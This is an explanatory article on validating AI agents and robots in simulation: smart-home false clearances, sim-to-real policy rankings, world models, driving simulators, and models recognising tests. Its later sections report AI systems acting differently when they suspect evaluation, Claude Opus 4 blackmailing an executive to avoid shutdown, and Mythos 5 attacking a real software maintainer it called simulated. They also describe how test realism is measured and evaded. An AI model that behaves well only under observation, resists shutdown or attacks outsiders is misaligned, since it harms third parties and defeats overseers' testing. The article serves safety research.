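SimuHome passed all 240 trials with a single light. The real home gave four different results for the same trials, depending on the check.

| Check | Real failures out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The home's software shows the change as soon as the command is reported complete | 240 |
| The software shows the change a set time after the command | 20 |
| The camera sees the change a set time after the command | 42 |
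| The light ends up in the right state | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera came from commands to turn a light off, where the check came within a quarter of a second and the lamp was still glowing. The lamp did go out, so the simulator's prediction was good enough for someone who only wants the lights off when they leave, but it would mislead an agent that checks immediately and bases its next action on what it sees. Some delays were much longer. When someone turned on a television by other means, the home's software kept reporting it as off for more than two and a half minutes.

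The simulator passed all 240 trials, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 1.25%. The camera showed that 42 of the same 240 trials had failed, or 17.5%, which is fourteen times as high. The rule was not wrong, because its bound applied only to the simulated lights. The 17.5% depends on how many trials combined an "off" command with an early check, so it is not a general failure rate.

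### Forecasting the false clearances

Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They sorted their early trials by what was being checked, whether the light was going on or off, and how the command reached it. For a group with *k* failures in *n* passes, the forecast risk was

(*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

The extra half stops a small group from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. Five failures in five trials, for example, give 92%.

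They then held the forecasts fixed and tested them on a new arrangement, in which opening a door switched on a lamp. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | First 36 trials | Later 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
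| One rate for each command route and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| The fixed risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Each device's own past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The profile beat the second method in all eleven sessions. But in seven of the eight later sessions, when curtains kept the lighting steady, it lost to a simple record of how long each device usually takes. Someone with an ordinary home might therefore do better by timing each device. Six of those eight sessions also produced identical results, so the 96 trials provide less evidence than 96 independent ones would. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the profile's ability to predict a simulator's mistakes in a new arrangement is still untested.

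Adding a second simulator did not help. The team compared its verdicts with SimuHome's on 160 of the real trials. The second simulator runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not judge the 40 trials that included a check after 0.05 seconds. It agreed with SimuHome on all of the other 120, including 21 in which the camera recorded a failure, because both simulators leave out the same real-world effects. Requiring a pass from both lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded a quarter of the trials.

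The main evidence comes from two lamps in one home, and nearly all of it from fixed scripts instead of AI agents. In the one valid physical test of an agent, the camera recorded 12 failures in 32 trials, again only for "off" commands. An office and a second home had no false clearances, but the cameras there could not time anything shorter than a second, and the devices in both places report a change only after confirming it. The study shows that a simulator can mark every trial as a pass and miss a common, repeatable failure, but it doesn't measure how many homes have the same problem.

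### The right order and the wrong numbers

Roboticists have compared simulation with reality on tasks harder than switching off a lamp. A robot's *policy* is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Roboticists run several policies in a simulator and on a real robot, then compare the success rates.

Studies usually report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the rates lie on a rising straight line. Many also report the *mean maximum rank violation*, which *SimFoundry* (2026) uses to measure how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. A policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or 0 if there is none. The metric is the average violation over all the policies. If three policies really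 succeed 64%, 53% and 24% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 11, 11 and 0 percentage points, and the average is 7.3.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap desktop robot arm and tested five systems on the same 45 arrangements of household objects, both in simulation and on the real arm. Four were policies fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to move the arm and used one of the four policies for grasping.

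| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

Simulation ranks the five systems in the same order as the real tests, with a rank violation of zero and a correlation of 0.90. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. The real order is itself uncertain, though, because the bottom two systems differ by a single run and chance could easily explain the five-run gap between the top two.

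The simulator does much worse on the measures used for the smart home. Of the 126 passes in simulation across the five systems, 57 were failures on the real arm, a false clearance risk of 45%. The simulated and real verdicts agreed in 158 of 225 pairs, or 70%.

One cause was a plastic bin. The real one was much lighter than its simulated copy, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. A heavy bin makes the task easier for every system, which raises all the scores without doing much to change their order. More generally, suppose a simulator's rates follow the rule

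simulated rate = 40% + 0.5 × real rate

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still overstate how often they succeed. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in the real world, and 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in simulation. The correlation between the simulated and real success rates is exactly 1, but the weakest policy's simulated rate is two and a half times its real one.

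The simulated ranking matches the real one only if the simulator's errors shift all the policies' scores by about the same amount. A hypothetical sixth system that succeeded 20% of the time on the real arm and gained only 9 points in simulation, as MolmoAct2 did, would score 29% in simulation. It would rank far below π0.5, which scored 49% in simulation but does slightly worse on the real arm.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. For Hickok's five systems, this error is 21 points. Hickok suggests treating simulated rates as an upper bound on real ones, but this doesn't hold for other simulators. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, yet most of its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low.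 In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained without simulated data put a spoon in a bowl every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation. Perhaps policies do best in the kind of world they were trained in, so that the direction of the error depends on the policy as well as the simulator.

### How far a good correlation carries

A simulator that ranks policies well in one study may not do so in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a common kind of robot policy.) The average rank correlation (1 for a perfect match, around 0 for a random order) was 0.70 for the best simulator and 0.40 for SIMPLER, a well-known simulator whose rankings had matched real ones in its original study. Another simulator ranked the policies perfectly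 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality.

With so few policies, these figures are noisy. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods for each task and found the rank statistics too unstable, so it pooled 16 combinations of method and task. But if some tasks are hard for every method in both simulation and reality, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulation results don't predict which method is better at any one task.

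A simulation that predicts task success well also may not predict safety. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on household tasks with separate safety rules, such as not knocking things over. It compared twelve combinations of policy, task and conditions, with 30 runs of each in simulation and 30 on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations, so the simulation did not predict how often violations would happen on the real arm. It did reveal a real fault, since one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real arm.

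Part of that mismatch may come from the measurement, because software judged the violations in simulation while a person judged them on the real arm, and the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones. Even so, a developer who validated this simulator on task success alone would not have known that its violation rates were uninformative.

### Simulators that learn from video

Building a simulator by hand is slow, so some researchers instead use a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. The policy acts on the predicted images as if they were real.

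Xu, Hu and colleagues (*World Models Dream of Success*, 2026) found that released world models often predict success for movements that fail. They had a real robot arm carry out sequences of movements for picking up and placing a cup, and recorded 30 sequences that failed. For 27 of them, a world model further trained on successful demonstrations predicted an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. A model trained mostly on successful attempts has few examples from which to learn what happens when the gripper opens too early.

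To fix this, the team altered the movements in successful recordings, carried out the altered versions, and trained the model on the results. The number of failures that looked like successes fell to 10 or 12 out of 30, depending on the training run. A model could also lower this number by predicting failure for everything. On one set of simulated tasks, the repaired model mistook hardly any failures for successes, but it also rated 99% of the successes as failures. Tests of a world model should therefore include real successes as well as real failures.

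World models also tend to miss the point at which a policy stops working. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with a conventional simulator. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the predictions understated the effect. The highest correlation between a world model's success rates and the simulator's was about 0.60, compared with 0.94 for a second run of the simulator. These figures measure agreement with another simulation, so they don't show how well the world models would predict results on real robots. However, a world model that can't reproduce sharp failures in a simulator is unlikely to do better at predicting them on a real robot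 arm.

World models can predict absolute success rates accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which models failures explicitly, reports predicted success rates within 2.4 points of the real ones on average.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Developers can use an inaccurate simulator if they measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials in both worlds and many more in simulation alone. In the simpler version of their method, the estimate of real performance is

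estimate = average of the *N* extra simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the *n* paired trials

The second term is the correction. If a simulator always scores a policy 0.2 too high, every difference is −0.2 and the correction removes the error completely.

In their first experiment, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects, with scores from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. On 60 objects tested in both worlds, the average was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. On about 700 further simulated objects it was 0.174. The estimate is

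0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

This is slightly below the real average because the simulator found the 60 objects a little easier than the rest.

The method helps when the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. The variance of the real scores was 0.104, so the average of 60 real scores has a standard error of √(0.104/60), or 0.042. The variance of the differences was 0.054, which gives a standard error of 0.030. More simulated trials can't reduce the uncertainty below 0.030, because that part comes entirely from the 60 pairs. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly a quarter, which is useful but modest.

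In another experiment, the policy succeeded almost every time, and its simulated and real scores were essentially unrelated. The differences between the simulated and real scores had about twice the variance of the real scores alone (0.029 against 0.014), so adding the simulation made the estimate less precise. A developer can compare these variances after a few dozen paired trials, before running thousands of simulated ones.

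The formula also assumes that the paired trials are a random sample of the situations of interest. In these experiments, the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated ones came from online collections. The drop from 0.188 to 0.174 may therefore reflect a different kind of object rather than chance. The formula would also work for the refund agent if the shop could replay a random sample of its real conversations in the simulator. But the formula estimates an average, and a few dozen real trials will probably include no rare disasters.

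### Cars

Rare disasters are the main concern with automated cars. Their developers have a great advantage over other roboticists because they have a huge stock of recorded driving. The simplest way to validate a driving simulator is to rebuild a recorded scene, let the software drive through it, and check whether the simulated car brakes and steers as the real one did.

Replaying recorded traffic works only until the simulated car does something the real car didn't. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind cannot react and may drive through it. Simulators therefore need artificial drivers, which developers also have to validate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, set a public challenge to test such drivers. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. They score well if the real traffic is typical of their 32 simulations on measures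 such as speed and distance from other vehicles.

A simulator can reproduce ordinary traffic realistically and still give the wrong crash rate. Because crashes are so rare, developers often simulate dangerous situations far more frequently than they occur, then give them less weight in the final figure. If simulated cars cut in a thousand times too often, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This correction depends on knowing how often drivers really cut in. If they do it twice as often as the developer thinks, the real rate of crashes from cutting in will be twice the estimate. Badithela and colleagues say this difficulty is why real-world tests remain the standard for self-driving cars.

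Regulators accept virtual tests under certain conditions. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, allows simulation especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and how its results correlate with physical tests. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires separate evidence of code verification, solution verification and validation, and, like the standard for medical devices, takes model risk into account.

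Neither regulation sets a single tolerance for all simulators, so manufacturers and authorities have to decide how closely a simulator's results must match real-world results. An authority deciding whether a particular car is safe enough for the road needs accurate numbers from the simulator, whereas an engineer choosing between two versions of the driving software needs only a correct ranking.

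## What if the AI system can tell that it is in a simulation?

The refund agent may behave differently in a simulation because it reads its surroundings, which may contain signs that the shop is fake. Its developers could test the exact weights, prompts and software they plan to deploy and still see behaviour that won't occur with real customers. Storms and bridges don't raise this problem, because a storm does the same thing whether or not a meteorologist is modelling it, and a bridge carries a test load just as it carries traffic.

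This weakens the main advantage of testing a real model instead of a simulated one. Geiger and Marsden could generalise from their foil because gold atoms are alike. Copies of an AI model are just as alike, but unlike gold, they may behave differently in a test. Things that adapt are a closer parallel to AI models. The digital organisms in Avida evolved to perform worse in the test environment, and people often change their behaviour when they know somebody is studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* applies the name to AI.

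*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that somebody is testing it. ("Belief" is shorthand here, since researchers can observe only a model's text, actions and internal activity.)

### Two beliefs with opposite effects

A model that believes it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, which hides misbehaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this evaluation awareness. It uses the term *simulation awareness* for a model's belief that nothing around it is real, which may lead the model to misbehave in ways it would not with real people.

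Suppose the refund agent makes a wrongful refund in 10% of real conversations. In the sandbox, its behaviour depends on what it takes the conversation for. (The figures are invented.)

| The agent treats the conversation as | Share of conversations | Wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 40% | 10% |
| A safety test | 40% | 2% |
| A game with no real money | 20% | 30% |

The overall rate of 10.8% is almost right, but only because two errors nearly cancel. If the developers make the orders look more convincing and the agent then treats the last group of conversations as real, the measured rate falls to 6.8%. The more realistic sandbox gives a worse estimate, just as shorter time steps made the coffee program agree less well with the thermometer.

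An AI system that believes it is being tested can hold different beliefs about what is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of safety prompts. When the model reasoned that it was in a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that it was in a test of its limits.

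### What gives a test away

Some clues come from flaws in the environment. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), AI agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. Early versions of the sensors counted time from zero at the start of the run, and two successive readings could have the same timestamp. Agents worked out that they were in a simulation, so the researchers switched to calendar dates and made the clock advance with each action.

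Other clues come from the task, and better sensors won't remove them. If a customer's first message asks for exactly the refund that the rules forbid, it looks like a test even on a perfect copy of the shop's website. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness in several open models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

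The style of a prompt can also affect whether a model says it is being evaluated. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, gave models programming questions along with a passage in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. The researcher's style, with its technical terms and citations, made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to say that they were in an evaluation. Even when told that they were deployed, models still answered "evaluation" between 15% and 55% of the time.

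That last result complicates experiments in which researchers tell one group of models that they are in a test and another group that they are in real use. If all the models in the first group suspect a test, but so do 40% of those in the second, the difference between the groups will show only 60% of the effect of suspicion.

### Measuring awareness

The simplest way to measure this awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test. Such statements are useful evidence, but the number found depends on how much the model writes down and on who or what searches the text. *Value Leakage* (2026) found higher awareness scores for Claude Opus 4.8 in its full reasoning than in summaries of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that its search tools sometimes missed such statements by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra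 when the tools processed a whole transcript at once.

A second approach is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, from ordinary chats to long coding sessions. They showed each transcript to a model, asked up to five questions about where it came from, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

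The benchmark then measures how well these scores separate the two groups by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier measurements of this kind. They had six models judge real coding sessions produced by each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. A benchmark could therefore seem easy to detect because the real transcripts it was compared with came from a model with a natural-looking style. The team adjusts for this. It also chooses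 the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one can work badly for another.

EvalDetectBench measures a model's ability to detect evaluations, which the model may never use during a task. Similarly, a person who could pick out a staged phone call when asked to compare two recordings might not suspect a staged call at work.

The third approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each model, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction. A *probe* then measures how far along that direction the activity for a new prompt lies. In every model,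 at least one layer separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, so a probe may be partly responding to exam-like wording.

The probe scores had almost no relation to what the models wrote. Their correlation with stated awareness of being tested never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions showed no sign of awareness. Yet when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, the model mentioned being in a test more often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly concludes that detecting a test, acting differently in it and responding to this kind of steering are only weakly connected.

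### Does suspicion change what models do?

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) illustrates how hard this question is to answer. The benchmark has eleven laboratory and household tasks in which following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as a curtain just above a candle the robot has to light. Models face each task in six settings, from chatting about an imaginary robot to controlling a simulated robot arm.

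Safety in chat did not reliably predict safety on the arm. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the robot simulator. All of the increase came from the three open models. For one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 80%.

In the Alt episodes where the models' reasoning was available, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single question and answer, and in 6% of those where the model controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the episodes that showed suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of those where it did not.

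The 15-point difference in this model's safety may have causes other than suspicion. An obvious hazard may both look like a test and persuade the model to stop. A model that has already decided to refuse may mention a test when explaining its refusal. Suspicion was also more common in the settings where models were safer anyway. Across all six models, unsafe actions occurred in 21% of single-answer episodes and 43% of step-by-step ones. With two single-answer episodes for every step-by-step one, as in SayDo, these rates would make the suspicious episodes look about 5 points safer even if suspicion had no effect. The distortion could be larger for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose behaviour varied much more between settings.

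Alt doubts that awareness systematically drives the outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and mixed bleach with acid.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario produced a much larger gap. An AI agent at a fictional company learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, so the comparison has the same weakness as SayDo's, although a gap this large is harder to explain away. It therefore doesn't prove that awareness hides misbehaviour, though people often cite it as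 proof.

To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that belief and keep everything else the same. *Value Leakage* added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The models' own values then slanted their answers much less. Because the explicit warning made such a difference, the models had probably not already been assuming they were being tested. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which a model's private suspicion would not necessarily do.

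Anthropic changed the belief more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the company weakened internal features that had grown stronger during safety training, several of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if suspicion had been holding the misbehaviour back. But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be worse at noticing harmful requests, so the experiment probably changed more than the belief.

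By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. This conflicts with the earlier findings less than it seems to, because a statement in the reasoning is only one sign of a belief, and adding or deleting it may not change the belief.

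A model's motives are even harder to establish. Many researchers suspect that a model which behaves well only under observation is protecting its goals from retraining. Baek and colleagues suggest that it may instead be giving AI researchers the interesting results they seem to want. They point out that models misbehave even when they suspect a test, which a model trying to hide its goals should avoid. They admit that such a model might not trust the clues that it is being tested. Either motive causes the same problem for someone estimating how often the refund agent will misbehave in the shop.

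### The Mythos 5 investigation

A security incident in July 2026 showed that a model can also make the opposite mistake and call real people simulated. AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its usual cyber safeguards. To solve the exercise, the model tried to attack an open-source software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Its reasoning referred to the people involved as "personas".

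Mythos 5 may have attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by going back to the point just before a key step in the attack. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, so they could add up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on, with another AI model imitating its tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

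After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when it carried on with the task with all 16 additions in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The evidence changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of the model's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. The team identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

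Anthropic found much the same in separate incidents from its own testing, where a faulty set-up had connected models to the internet. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

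One weakness of the follow-up runs is that their tools, unlike those in the incident, were simulated, so a model that called them fake was right. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of these runs because its simulation awareness was too high for AISI to interpret the results.

The same problem affected a larger evaluation, in which eight models faced 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These figures can't be read as a simple ranking of the models:

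- GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated in 89% of runs. Its rate may be too high, because it might be more careful with people it took for real.
- Newer Claude models such as Opus 5.5 often suspected a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Their rates may be too low, and AISI can't tell how much of the apparent improvement is real.
- Mythos 5 suspected such a test in only 2% of runs, so this kind of awareness probably did little to hold its rate down.

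*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes justified an attack by pointing out that the target was simulated, but this may have been an excuse rather than the cause. The model described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others. Only some of the errors it reported in the simulation were real. It once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63.

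Ten scenarios were chosen because they had provoked the most misbehaviour. Adding a sentence to them saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced the most serious attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The sentence did not make the simulation more convincing, so uncertainty about the rules must explain a good part of the behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake, because models have said the same thing in real use. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and in the incidents, models attacked real targets while calling them simulated. The advice is sound for deciding whether a model has a dangerous tendency, but it doesn't make GPT-6 Astra's 32% an estimate of how often the model would attack real people.

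Rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In AISI's evaluation, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The teams counted somewhat different actions, but a gap that wide leaves the rate in real exercises very uncertain. In Anthropic's simulation, both models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

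### Making tests harder to recognise

Testing works much better against an agent that can't tell a test from real use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses this as a game between a tester and an agent that may have bad aims. Repeated simulations expose an agent that sometimes misbehaves, so even an agent with bad aims has a reason to behave well most of the time.

Suppose the refund agent would cheat in 10% of the conversations it believes are real. If it believes all 20 tests are real, the chance that it cheats in none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it recognises nine tests in ten and doesn't cheat in those, it cheats in 1% of tests, and the chance that it cheats in none of the 20 rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

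Many recent safety tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the users and tools around the model under test. An earlier attempt to make these simulations more realistic added a filter that rejects the simulator's less believable moves before the tested model sees them. Models could usually still tell the filtered simulation from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two further methods in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

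In the first method, the simulator drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticises each version, the simulator revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The second method, for coding tasks, runs the tested model inside software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that the model's instructions and tool descriptions match those in deployment.

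Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism by showing the tested model one test transcript and one real one, and asking which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose the test transcript. This share would be 50% if the model could not distinguish the test from real use.

| Tested model | All tasks: ordinary test | All tasks: with criticism and revision | Coding tasks: ordinary test | Coding tasks: with deployment software |
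|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped with every model, and on coding tasks combining them worked better than using either alone. But the gains are modest. Even after the changes, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 picked out the real transcript more than 90% of the time, and both are older than the models developers most need to test now. The first method also uses the tested model as critic and final judge. This resembles calibration, although the simulation does have to seem real to that model.

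As the tests became more realistic, the simulator drifted from what they were meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms seldom reflected the test's purpose. The more realistic tests also contained fewer blatantly harmful requests and more harm hidden in routine work. Concerning behaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5. Because the requests changed along with the realism, these shifts don't show the effect of awareness of the simulation alone.

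Replaying real conversations avoids much of this, because people wrote the messages for their own reasons. In the Deployment Simulation study by Williams and colleagues, three measures of awareness stayed within 2.6 times their rates in real use. A replay still contains earlier replies by another model, though. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, the original author's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Replays also can't supply situations that have never happened, including many that safety testers worry about.

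### When a model says nothing

After the makers of the simulated habitat fixed the clocks, only three of the agents' reports across 672 runs contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and in those three no agent claimed to be in a simulation. The researchers say that their corrections changed what the agents wrote, but can't guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

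Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed why this caution is necessary. They trained models to add a harmless kind of label to computer code more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the figures don't measure how common silent awareness is, but they show that a model can still behave differently in tests after detectable mentions of the test are removed from its reasoning.

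Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to recognise a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

With a range that wide, a tester may be unable to say what a good score means. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.
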